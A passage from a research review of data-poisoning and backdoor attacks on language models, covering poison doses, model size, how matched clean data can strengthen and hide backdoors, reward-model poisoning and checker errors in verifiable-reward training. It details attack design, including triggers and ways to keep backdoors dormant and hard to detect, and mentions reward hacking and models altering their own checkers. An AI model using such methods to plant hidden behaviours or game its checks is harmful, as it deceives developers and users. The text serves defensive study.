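Much of the gap probably comes from the behaviour itself. Saying "Sure" requires learning only one word, and GPT-3.5-turbo could already write German, but the hidden command was a long string that the model had to reproduce exactly alongside a correct one. The hidden command's trigger was also harder to isolate, because every clean example contained a date from another year and the model had to learn that one particular year was different. Apart from the year, the clean and poisoned versions of a conversation were identical up to the added command. The language-switching trigger, by contrast, was a string that ordinary questions do not contain.

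Results on code support the same conclusion. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tried to teach OpenAI's models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. They used up to 100 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 and trained for five passes. Most models did not learn the behaviour, but GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree with 100 poisoned examples.

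Training settings complicate any comparison, because more passes over the data expose the model to the same poison more often. Pallakonda and colleagues used two passes and a learning rate four times as high as Souly and colleagues used for Llama. Both choices should have reduced the number of poisoned examples needed, which makes the nature of the behaviour a more plausible reason that the number was high. However, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and its learning rates are not directly comparable with those for full fine-tuning.

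The number of poisoned examples needed can depend entirely on how success is defined. Tan and colleagues also poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo, and from about 50 examples it almost always answered triggered requests with only the word "Sure". The threshold is therefore about 50 if saying "Sure" counts as success. If the model must give harmful help, the tests found no threshold, because the attack success rate stayed near zero with as many as 400 poisoned examples. The cut-off also matters for the hidden command, though less. The run that reached 88.6% fails the 90% rule but would have passed the 80% cut-off that Souly and colleagues used.

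For a given behaviour, model and training procedure, the number of poisoned examples needed stays roughly constant as the amount of clean data grows. A figure such as 250 may not hold in a different setting, so attackers cannot rely on it there and developers cannot treat it as a safe limit.

### Do larger models need less poison?

Larger models usually learn more from each example, which should make them easier to poison. Wan and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. With 100 poisoned examples, their attack on sentiment labels worked more than twice as often on the 3-billion-parameter model as on the 770-million-parameter one. But when they tried to degrade answers on arbitrary tasks, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was the most robust. Its scores fell by 25.0 points, compared with 36.9 for the smallest. Bowen and colleagues noted that this comparison used three sizes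 of one model and had no error bars.

Their own study covered 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training set held 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned. The study used three kinds of poison: helpful answers to harmful requests, mixed into excerpts from books; hostile answers to questions about a politician; and the insecure-code backdoor, which was the only one with a trigger.

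For each model, Bowen and colleagues measured how far its score for the unwanted behaviour rose during fine-tuning. They then estimated how this rise depended on the logarithm of the number of parameters, allowing for differences between model families and doses. After five passes over the data, the results were:

| Poison | Extra rise per unit of log model size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 |
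| Hostility to a politician | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Insecure-code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, the first figure means that a 72-billion-parameter model's harmfulness score would rise by about 0.24 more than a 1.5-billion-parameter model's, a substantial difference on a scale from 0 to 1. The backdoor estimate is in the same direction but is not statistically significant.

Google's Gemma-2 was the one family whose larger versions learned less from the poisoned data. Bowen and colleagues put the probability that this reversal was real at 96% for harmful requests and above 99.9% for political hostility. The smallest Gemma-2 model may have been unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones unusually robust. Without Gemma-2, the overall trend of larger models learning more from poisoned data becomes significant for all three kinds of poison at almost every stage of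 training. But the researchers excluded Gemma-2 after seeing the results, and the exception suggests that how a developer trains a model can matter more than its size.

The study showed that a fixed dose has a larger effect on a larger model, but it did not find the smallest dose that works on each. Its score compares a model with itself before fine-tuning instead of with a control trained on clean data, so it includes any change that the book excerpts caused. Bowen and colleagues found no sign that the trend weakened at the lower doses they tested, but their lowest dose, 0.5% of the data, was far above the poisoned shares in the pretraining experiments.

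Large models are vulnerable too. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a dataset in which 100 examples (2%) were harmful requests with answers, each accompanied by text urging the model to comply. GPT-4o refused 94% of harmful test requests containing this text before fine-tuning and 4% afterwards.

Researchers who looked for a threshold found that it varied little with model size. Tan and colleagues placed it near 50 examples for models of both 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. In a pretraining experiment, Souly and colleagues found it between 100 and 250 documents for models that differed more than twentyfold in size. Their larger models also had more clean data, which may have diluted the poison slightly, and they suggest that these models' greater sensitivity to each example may have cancelled this out. Both effects could be real but too small to detect with such widely spaced doses.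 On this evidence, larger models need no more poison than smaller ones and may need somewhat less.

The experiments of Halder and colleagues concern a different effect of poison, the damage to a model's predictions of clean text. They pretrained models based on OLMo, an open design, with a share $\varepsilon$ of the training tokens corrupted, and compared each with a clean-trained control. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately

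$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}.$$

Both $C$ and $a$ were higher for larger models when the researchers matched the length of training to model size. These two increases have opposite consequences. If $C_1$ and $a_1$ describe a small model and $C_2$ and $a_2$ a large one, the ratio of the damage is

$$\frac{\Delta_2}{\Delta_1} = \frac{C_2}{C_1}\,\varepsilon^{\,a_2-a_1}.$$

The higher $C_2$ makes the large model more fragile at high shares. As the share falls, the second factor shrinks, and eventually the large model would be less fragile than the small one.

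Extending these curves down to the tiny shares a backdoor needs would be risky, because Halder and colleagues deliberately used larger shares than backdoor studies do, and the fitted exponent changed as training went on. In their regression model, the exponent also depends on the amount of clean data per feature. For one typical setting, with the best cap $\tau$, the exponent is 0.5 when clean examples of each feature are scarce and 1 when they are plentiful. Cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth would then reduce the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second.

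## When does clean data weaken poison, and when does it strengthen it?

Souly and colleagues found that a hundredfold increase in clean fine-tuning data hardly changed how well a backdoor worked. Clean data can even strengthen poison. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned examples that had almost no effect on their own but planted a backdoor once mixed with clean examples in the training set.

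### Number lists that teach German

The main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through text unrelated to the trait. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user whose first name served as the trigger. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so the poisoned examples contained no German. An uninstructed copy of Qwen3-8B wrote the clean lists, for users with other names or no name. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model for ten passes over the data and asked them everyday questions.

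Copies trained on 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which cut the poisoned share from 100% to 4.8%. Copies trained on this mix answered in German on 72.0% of prompts with the trigger name and 0% of all other prompts.

Adding data also lengthens training, but this does not explain the rise. When the researchers trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture had taken, the rate of German answers stayed at 0%. Even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data produced German in at most 4.0% of answers. Repeated passes over the data are not the cause either, since a single pass over 50,000 poisoned and a million clean lists gave a rate of 84.0%.

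In another test, the training set always held 30,000 lists and only the poisoned share varied. The German rate was 0% with no poison, peaked at 58.7% with a 30% share, and returned to 0% when every list was poisoned. In a second set of runs, on newly generated data, the rate averaged 36.7% at the 30% share and peaked at a 35% share, so the rise and fall is better established than the peak's height or position. Adding clean lists to 15,000 poisoned ones raised the rate from 0% to 98.7% in Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google.

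### Bird names, reward hacking and handwritten digits

Subliminal learning works only when both models start from the same weights, so the German result could have been specific to that setting. The bird-name experiment rules this out, because no model wrote the poison. Clarke and colleagues put the trigger name in front of 600 requests to name a bird and paired the requests with obsolete bird names from an 1838 book. Betley and colleagues had earlier found that such answers can lead a model to talk as if it lived in the 19th century. The clean examples had other user names and answers from the same book, but with bird names still in use today.

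With the poison alone, Qwen3-8B gave 19th-century answers to 8.1% of general questions that included the trigger name. With 20,000 clean examples added, the rate was 71.9% for Qwen and 77.3% for Gemma. When the researchers kept Gemma's total number of examples and steps the same but used only 100 poisoned examples, the rate was 7.7%. A language model judged these answers. A rater who checked 220 of its positive verdicts by hand found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 55.5%, so the true rates are probably well below the reported ones. The remaining answers often contained archaic fragments, which also appeared only with the trigger name.

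The next experiment trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, which means gaming the stated measure of success instead of doing the task well. Developers sometimes train on such examples under an inoculation prompt, which openly asks for the bad behaviour so that the model ties it to the request and does not adopt it by default. Here the inoculation prompt was the trigger. Every training set had 970 examples and took the same number of steps. With 970 poisoned examples, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. With 194 poisoned and 776 clean examples, the figure was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and 4.5% under an ordinary assistant prompt.

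That effect is modest, and reporting each run at the best of its five checkpoints slightly inflates it. The effect was larger when the researchers trained a student model on number lists from a teacher model, which they had trained to be misaligned towards users with one name. A student trained on 300,000 poisoned lists alone gave misaligned answers to 13.5% of prompts with that name. When clean lists from the same teacher replaced some of the poisoned ones, keeping the total at 300,000, the rate reached 74.6%.

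The last experiment used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white square in one corner, all labelled 7. The training set also held 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, and the researchers tested whether the square would make the network misread these digits too. The network labelled 9.8% of them as 7 when they carried the square. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the square to the training set, that share rose to 60.5%. The number of training steps was fixed, so the network saw each poisoned image about 38 times in the first case and only 8 times in the second.

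### The clean data has to resemble the poison

Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the digit network's error rate to 6.2%. Only clean images of the same digits as the poison strengthened the backdoor. The language models behaved similarly. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with Alpaca, a common set of general instructions, the German rate fell to 0%. When they replaced only half the lists, the rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% with answers written by Qwen3-8B, and to 10.4% with Alpaca's own answers.

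In the bird experiment, the clean examples that strengthened the poison most gave the modern names of the same species that appeared in the poison. In a set of 5,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned, they produced a rate of 60.1% on Qwen3-8B, compared with 39.8% for current names of other birds from the 1838 book. General instructions again had no effect. The pattern held less strictly in the reward-hacking experiment, where Alpaca gave a rate of 9.7%, compared with 6.7% for poison alone, while mathematical word problems gave 6.0%.

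The poison must also differ from the clean data in some visible way. In nine settings of the German experiment, including some with rates above 90%, the researchers deleted the names from all the prompts. The rate then dropped to 0% in all nine.

### Two unknowns and one equation

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large coefficients. Suppose the student can attribute the trait to the task (continuing number lists) or to the trigger (the name). Write $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ for the two contributions, in units where the teacher's full trait is 1. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, so it fixes only their sum:

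$$b_{\text{task}} + b_{\text{trig}} \approx 1.$$

The pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) fit equally well, so the penalty determines the split. The penalty is $a\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$, with $a$ much smaller than $c$ because the researchers assume that the network represents the task far more strongly than a name. With their illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the penalty is 50 if everything is attributed to the task and 1,500 if everything is attributed to the trigger. The split with the smallest penalty gives 97% to the task and 3% to the trigger. An everyday question contains the name but no number list, so the student shows only 3% of the trait.

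A clean example contains the task without the trigger or the trait, which adds a second equation:

$$b_{\text{task}} \approx 0.$$

Now only (0, 1) fits, and the trait belongs to the trigger. For $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the student minimises

$$n_p(1-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}})^2 + q\,n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + a\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2,$$

where $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same task. Setting both derivatives to zero gives the share of the trait that the student attributes to the trigger:

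$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}.$$

The formula can be compared with the German experiment by setting $q = 1$ for number lists and $q = 0$ for general instructions.

| Poisoned lists | Clean examples | $L$ | Measured German rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | None | 0.03 | 0% |
| 100,000 | None | 0.03 | At most 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 20,000 general instructions | 0.03 | 0% |
| 400 | 100,000 number lists | 0.21 | 0% |
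| 1,500 | 100,000 number lists | 0.50 | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 number lists | 0.76 | 72.0% |

The near match in the last row is a coincidence, because nobody fitted $a$ and $c$ to the data and $L$ is not a rate. The formula should be judged on the order of the rows, which it gets right. It also predicts the rise and fall at a fixed total, with the peak at a poisoned share of $\sqrt{q}/(1+\sqrt{q})$, or 50% for perfectly matched clean data. The measured peaks at 30% and 35% would imply a $q$ of about 0.2 to 0.3, which is low for clean lists that are nearly identical to the poison except for the name.

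Measurements inside two of the students support this account. An instruction to speak German moves Qwen3-8B's internal state 736 units in a particular direction. Training on poison alone moved one student's state slightly in that direction on every prompt, by 100 units with the trigger name and 51 with other names. Training on the mixture moved another student's state 600 units with the trigger name and hardly at all with other names.

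The regression fails in other cases. Gemma began to learn German from about 50,000 poisoned lists without clean data and reached 100% with 200,000, although the regression implies that poison alone never works. More of both kinds of data can also make the attack less effective, contrary to what the regression implies. With the misaligned teacher, 4,743 poisoned lists in a set of 100,000 gave a misalignment rate of 70%, while 150,000 of each kind gave 26%. The training algorithm matters too, since Gemma never learned to answer in German with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of the usual AdamW. Clarke and colleagues call the regression a simplified hypothesis, which seems right.

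Clean data can strengthen a backdoor in the phrase-counting classifier of Wan and colleagues, even though a clean example without the trigger leaves the trigger's weight unchanged. The size of each poisoned update to that weight also depends on the other weights, which clean data can change. If features that the poison shares with clean data already predict the poisoned example's label with a score of 4, the update is proportional to $1/(1+e^4)$, or 0.018. If clean examples have pushed that score down to 0, the factor is 0.5, about 28 times as large.

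### Clean data confines a backdoor to its trigger

When poison works by itself, the same contrast determines which prompts it affects. For a test prompt that contains the training task, unlike the everyday questions above, the regression predicts 0.99 of the trait with the trigger and 0.96 without it when the model is trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples lowers these predictions to 0.77 and 0.01, which makes the attack somewhat weaker and much harder to notice.

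The digit network shows this on the digits 0 to 4, which the researchers poisoned. Trained on poison alone, it learned to call these digits 7 when they carried the white square, but it also called 83.5% of them 7 when they did not. Clean images corrected the error on digits without the square, but the network still called digits with the square 7.

In a more realistic case, Pallakonda and colleagues found that a hidden command usually stayed inactive without its trigger only when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones. They conclude that the attacker must not use more poisoned data than clean data.

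Their results, broken down by the number of clean examples, fit another reading at least as well.

| Clean examples | Runs that learned the attack | Runs that also stayed quiet | Median rate of the command without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

Of the 35 runs with at least 1,988 clean examples, 34 stayed quiet, compared with 4 of the 28 runs with fewer. Grouping the runs by the ratio of poison to clean data separated them less sharply, with 31 of 36 staying quiet in one group and 7 of 27 in the other. The comparison is only suggestive, because the cut-off was chosen after seeing the results and runs with more clean data also trained for longer. The model may need a certain number of contrasting examples to stay quiet, regardless of the amount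 of poison.

Souly and colleagues built such contrast into their fine-tuning sets by matching every poisoned example with a refusal, and they increased only the unrelated data a hundredfold. In the regression's terms, $q$ was close to 0 for the extra data, so the flat response they observed is expected. Their result is therefore compatible with that of Clarke and colleagues. The effect of the poison without the matching refusals is unknown. It might have failed or produced a model that helped with harmful requests from anyone.

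Clean data can make a backdoor more specific to its trigger, even when the model sees that data after the poison. After Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on a few batches made up entirely of poison, the model sometimes switched to German on phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further clean pretraining quickly eliminated these false activations, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly.

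Clean data can confine misbehaviour to prompts with a particular feature even when no attacker chose that feature. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Fine-tuning on insecure code alone can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In mixtures with up to 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to standard test questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. The helpful conversations had taught the model to behave well in conversation, but code-like formatting still triggered misbehaviour.

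### When clean data does weaken poison

Clean data weakens poison most when nothing in the prompt distinguishes poisoned examples from clean ones. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice without a trigger, and 19.0% to 25.0% of its answers to general questions became misaligned. Adding 30,000 general instructions reduced the rate to between 3.4% and 6.4%, around the original model's 4.8%. When they repeated the mixture with a trigger on the poisoned examples, the rate was again near the original level on prompts without the trigger, but between 49.4% and 54.2% on prompts with it. Even when the poisoned examples have no trigger, findings by Dubiński and colleagues suggest that some misalignment could survive on prompts that closely resemble the financial examples.

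Clean examples that contain the trigger should weaken a backdoor directly, because they contradict it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues tested this with inoculation prompts in five settings. In one, a model was meant to learn French, but not the capitals, from answers written entirely in capitals. As they attached the inoculation prompt to a larger share of safe examples, the unwanted trait appeared much less often under that prompt, although the decline was not steady in every setting.

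Safe examples had to use the prompt's exact wording to weaken the trait much under that prompt. When they used rephrasings instead, the model showed the trait much less often under other requests for it, but almost as often as before under the original prompt. A developer who does not know an attacker's trigger therefore cannot write the examples that would weaken it. Any developer could add safe examples under a variety of unrelated prompts, but these made the trait appear less often where nobody had asked for it, which would make an attacker's backdoor harder to detect.

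Dilution alone can also weaken poison if the amount of poison is close to the minimum needed to work. With 500 poisoned number lists and 25,000 clean ones, the two runs by Clarke and colleagues reached German rates of 10% and 24%. With 200,000 clean lists, they reached 0% and 2%, and only about one training batch in three contained a poisoned list. Tripling the poison to 1,500 lists removed this protection. The highest German rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean lists.

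### Reading a dose-response curve

The shape of a dose-response curve thus depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. With 100,000 clean lists and a growing number of poisoned ones, the German rate was 0% at 400, 18.0% at 500, 32.7% at 650, 70.0% at 1,500 and 72.0% at 5,000. This curve has a threshold followed by a plateau, much like the curves for ordinary backdoors. The threshold is imprecise, because repeated sets of runs at 500 gave quite different results. It also moved with the batch size, and 500 poisoned lists never worked with batches of 64 or fewer.

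When clean data is added to a fixed amount of poison, the poison's effect can stay the same, as in the fine-tuning runs of Souly and colleagues, or grow, or shrink if poison is scarce. When the total amount of data is fixed, the effect can rise and then fall as the poisoned share increases. An experimenter who tries a share of 100% and sees no effect may then wrongly conclude that lower shares are safe.

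A developer who checks a suspect batch by fine-tuning a test model on it alone makes the same mistake. The 5,000 poisoned number lists would pass this check, and reading them would not help because they contain only numbers. A better test would mix the batch with the kind of data it will join and compare the resulting model with a control trained on clean data. The test prompts would also need to include whatever sets the batch apart, since even the model that answered 72% of triggered prompts in German looked normal under every other name.

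It is uncertain how often this matters in practice. Clarke and colleagues worked with models of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters and mostly trained small sets of added weights. They found no such effect for the risky financial advice, which did its damage without any clean data. Batches whose examples do not display the trait are the most likely to go undetected. For such batches, the researchers propose removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as templates and tags, before combining data from several suppliers. They have not tested this as a defence, though deleting the names removed the German backdoor every time.

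## Why does it take more poison to get through a reward model?

In supervised fine-tuning, about 100 poisoned examples can make a model comply with harmful requests. Attacks through a reward model have needed a thousand or more. In these attacks, the attacker can influence only what the reward model learns, and doesn't write or score the answers that the final model learns from.

### The poison has to pass two steps

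The poison must first change the reward model so that it scores bad answers highly. The language model must then generate such answers during reinforcement learning for the training to reinforce them.

What the second step requires follows from the exact solution of the reinforcement learning objective, which reweights each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Take a prompt with the trigger, and suppose that every harmful answer scores $\Delta$ points more than every safe one. If the model starts with a probability $p_0$ of answering harmfully, it ends with a probability $p$ given by

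$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\, e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

A model that starts with 5% harmful answers needs $\Delta/\beta = 2.9$ to reach 50%, and one that starts with 0.1% needs 6.9. A well-aligned starting model therefore needs a much more strongly poisoned reward model to reach the same rate of harmful answers.

The difficulty is greater in practice because reinforcement learning can reinforce only the answers the model produces. If training includes 2,000 prompts with the trigger and the model answers each once, a model that starts out giving harmful answers 5% of the time would produce about 100 for the reward model to favour, while one that starts at 0.1% would produce about two.

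### Rando and Tramèr: 212 examples or 2,100

Rando and Tramèr measured the dose for each step separately. They used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-2 and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's preference data, about 42,500 pairs. They added the trigger to a random share of the pairs and swapped the labels on those pairs. They then measured how often each reward model scored the safer answer above the more harmful one. When the trigger is present, a lower rate means a stronger attack.

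| Poisoned share | Poisoned count | With trigger, 7B | With trigger, 13B | Without trigger, 7B | Without trigger, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.3% | 76.3% | 73.1% | 76.6% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 42.5% | 45.1% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| 1% | About 430 | 42.3% | 42.0% | 74.6% | 75.8% |
| 3% | About 1,280 | 38.2% | 29.5% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| 4% | About 1,700 | 30.4% | 31.4% | 74.0% | 76.0% |
| 5% | About 2,130 | 28.2% | 28.7% | 74.4% | 77.0% |
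| 10% | 4,253 | 27.2% | 28.4% | 74.1% | 75.2% |

Averaged over the two sizes, 212 poisoned pairs cut accuracy with the trigger from 75% to 44%. A reward model that ranks 73% of pairs correctly would score 27% if it reversed every judgement. By that measure, poisoning 0.5% of the data moved the smaller model about two thirds of the way to a complete reversal, and poisoning 5% moved it nearly all the way. Accuracy without the trigger stayed within 2 points of the unpoisoned model's at every poisoning rate.

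Rando and Tramèr then used PPO to train chat models of both sizes against the 7-billion-parameter reward models. Each chat model answered 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and an unpoisoned reward model scored the answers. The trigger made the answers visibly more harmful once the poisoned share reached 5%, or about 2,130 pairs, and more so at 10%. In the published sample answers, models at 4% still responded harmlessly. Changing the chat model thus took about ten times as much poison as breaking the reward model. Rando and Tramèr report a shift in scores but no attack success rate, so 5% is the share at which the effect becomes visible, not necessarily reliable.

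The average score of answers to prompts without the trigger also held steady, but this average is a weak test of quality. Several published answers from the 10% models to such prompts are only an ellipsis. The unpoisoned models were not much better and often replied "Sorry, what?"

### What changed between 4% and 5%

The smaller reward model's accuracy with the trigger was 30% at a dose of 4% and 28% at 5%, so accuracy alone can't explain why the chat model changed at one dose and not the other. Accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher it scores. Rando and Tramèr found that this gap grew with the dose. They also reused the preference prompts for PPO, so a higher dose gave the chat model more prompts with the trigger and more chances to produce a harmful answer. A developer who used fresh prompts for PPO would remove those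 chances.

Their other tests varied the attack:

- Choosing the most harmful pairs, as judged by a clean reward model, gave no consistent advantage. At 0.5%, the reward model's accuracy with the trigger was 49%, compared with 43% for random pairs. At 3%, it was 29%, compared with 38%.
- Poisoning only conversations about murder had a similar effect on the reward model. The chat model, however, now changed at 3% instead of 5%. It answered harmfully on that topic and seldom on others.
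- A second pass of PPO also made the attack work at 3%, though less well than a single pass at 5%.
- Six other triggers, one of them a single token, worked about as well on the reward model.
- Model size made no clear difference to either step.

Rando and Tramèr infer from the second pass that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than the number the model sees. Two passes at 3% included more poisoned prompts than one pass at 5%, about 2,550 compared with 2,130. But the 5% run also used a more heavily poisoned reward model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the share.

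The dose is probably high partly because the poisoned examples were weak. Rando and Tramèr could only swap labels on answers that Anthropic had already collected, and the worse answer in a pair is sometimes barely harmful. When they used the same poisoned data for supervised fine-tuning alone, at 5% and 10%, the backdoor did not work on new topics. They credit reinforcement learning with making a backdoor generalize. But Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that worked on new harmful requests by fine-tuning on 100 examples of outright compliance, so weak examples explain the earlier failure at least as well. An attacker who could write the answers might need fewer than 2,000 pairs.

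### Best-of-Venom: both steps, measured

*Best-of-Venom* uses better poison and measures both steps on the same attacks. The attacker wants the model to praise or criticise a chosen company, group or organisation in ordinary answers, with no trigger. Baumgärtner and colleagues had a language model rewrite good answers so that they mentioned the target. They added 2,000 pairs to 43,835 from Anthropic's helpfulness data (4.6% of the original set) and 3,500 pairs to 348,718 from a collection based on Reddit votes (1.0%). They also added some of the rewritten answers to the SFT data, at a share of 2.3% for the Anthropic set and 5.1% for the Reddit set.

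Poisoning barely changed the reward models' accuracy on ordinary pairs, which was 71.8% with and without poison on the Anthropic data, and 72.7% with poison and 72.6% without on the Reddit data. But the poisoned models scored an answer with the planted opinion above the original good answer much more often than the clean ones did. The rate rose from 22% to about 88% on the Anthropic data and from 65% to about 90% on the Reddit data.

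For reinforcement learning, the researchers used best-of-N, a simple method in which the model writes 32 answers to each prompt and trains on the one the reward model scores highest. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 combinations of target, sentiment and data set had succeeded, meaning that the share of answers with the planted sentiment showed a rising trend and reached at least 10%. In one case, favourable mentions of refugees rose from 3.1% of answers before the first round to 20.2%, 78.6% and 99.7% after successive rounds. Criticism was harder to plant than praise and accounted for five of the six failures.

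The results suggest a rough threshold for each step. With one exception, attacks succeeded only when the reward model preferred the planted answer at least 82.8% of the time. Every attack succeeded when the language model already gave such answers more than 5.3% of the time before the first round. A thoroughly poisoned reward model was not enough, since three of the six failures had one above the 82.8% threshold. In all three, the language model had started at 5.3% or below. The starting rate matters because of sampling. A model that mentions the target in 3% of its answers has a 62% chance of mentioning it at least once in 32 attempts, but at 0.6% the chance is only 18%.

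Both thresholds come from 24 cases, and the researchers set them after seeing the results, so the exact numbers will not transfer to other settings, though the need for both conditions probably will. When the researchers had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned model's answers, it seldom picked one that mentioned the target until most of the answers did. The researchers therefore advise developers to take their SFT and reward-model data from different sources.

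The attack had obvious side effects. In ten of the twelve attempts to make the final model praise a target, at least 93% of its answers expressed the planted opinion, even when the subject was unrelated. The reward model's bias also spread to comparable companies and groups. When the researchers substituted one for each target, the reward models trained on the Anthropic data still preferred the planted answer 64% of the time.

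### RLHFPoison: longer answers from swapped labels

Annotators can usually rank answers but not rewrite them. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested what ranking alone can achieve. They tried to make LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model, give longer answers, which cost more where a service charges by the token. In a data set of 330,000 pairs of answers labelled for harmlessness, they swapped the labels of 5%, about 16,500 pairs. They picked pairs in which the losing answer was much longer than the winner, but which a clean reward model scored about equally, so that the swaps would do little harm to safety.

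The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and 73% of answers were longer than those of a control model trained on clean data. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%. When labels were swapped at random among pairs with a longer losing answer, only 57% of answers were longer than the control's, and 13.7% were harmful. An attacker who selects pairs carefully can therefore lengthen more answers and add fewer harmful ones with the same amount of poisoned data, but needs access to the entire data set, which an ordinary annotator would not have.

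The attack failed at 1%, or about 3,300 labels. The lowest rate that worked was 3%, or about 9,900 labels. Other versions at 5% gave similar results, with 74% of answers longer for a 13-billion-parameter model and 69% longer with Anthropic's harmlessness data. When the goal was exclamation marks instead, the attack raised the share of answers containing them from 1.7% to 76.3%.

Wang and colleagues also tried to limit the effect to questions that open with a common question word. With this trigger, 70% of answers were longer than the control's, but so were 54% of answers without it. The share of harmful answers to questions without the trigger rose from 8.5% to 14.3%, so the backdoor's effects were far from limited to questions with the trigger.

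In their results, the reward model that favoured long answers most had trained for a single pass over the data, but the chat model trained against it lengthened its answers least. More passes of PPO strengthened the attack even when the reward model stayed the same. A test of the reward model alone is therefore a poor guide to how the final model will behave.

### Newer models, and the question of share or count

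Reward-model poisoning looks even harder in tests on newer models. Sanderson and colleagues repeated the attack in 2026 on Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, using the same Anthropic data. Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect by itself and worked only when the SFT data was poisoned too. On the smallest Qwen3, with 1.7 billion parameters, the attack failed even at 10%. These results cast doubt on whether 5% is enough when only the reward model is poisoned, because Rando and Tramèr, who reported that figure, had also left the poison in their SFT data. They state that the attack works without it but give no numbers. The disagreement is consistent with the formula above, since poisoned SFT data raises $p_0$.

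*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods using 50 to 200 poisoned examples, and poisoning through a reward model produced the weakest backdoors. The older results also imply that this attack would fail with so few examples. None of these reward-model experiments used a language model with more than 13 billion parameters, so the doses needed for the largest models remain unknown.

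No one has shown whether the share or the number of poisoned pairs determines success. Rando and Tramèr kept the size of the data set fixed, so their 5% could equally be a requirement for about 2,000 pairs. *Best-of-Venom* comes closest to testing this. Baumgärtner and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic and Reddit data, with 2,000 poisoned pairs of the same mix in each data set. On the Anthropic data, where these pairs were 4.6% of the total, the preference for planted answers rose from 22% to 88%. On the Reddit data, where they were 0.6%, it rose from 65% to 79%. This hints that clean preference data dilutes poison that has no trigger, although the two data sets differ in many ways besides size. The fine-tuning results suggest that the number of pairs would matter more for a backdoor, but a proper test would have to keep the poisoned pairs fixed and vary the amount of clean data.

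### Rewards from a rule have no labels to swap

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a checker, a program that compares the final answer with a key or runs the model's code against tests. With GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to a prompt, and each answer earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The update depends on how far that reward lies from the group's average $\bar r$, measured in the group's standard deviation $s$:

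$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}.$$

If two answers out of eight pass, each of those two gets an advantage $A_i$ of about 1.7 and each of the other six gets about −0.6, so training makes the passing answers more likely. This process uses no preference labels, so an attacker has none to swap.

GRPO itself does not provide this protection. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an attack on image generators in which poisoned preference pairs bias a learned reward, and GRPO then trains the generator on that reward. A chat model would have the same weakness if its developer combined checkers with a learned reward for helpfulness.

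A checker also depends on data. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found four places where errors enter: the answer keys, the software that extracts and compares answers, the tests or judging models themselves, and any access that lets the model alter its own checker. Most of these errors are accidents, but an outsider who contributes problems could plant some of them. A simple model shows what random errors do. If a checker passes a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and fails a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, the average learning signal shrinks by the factor

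$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

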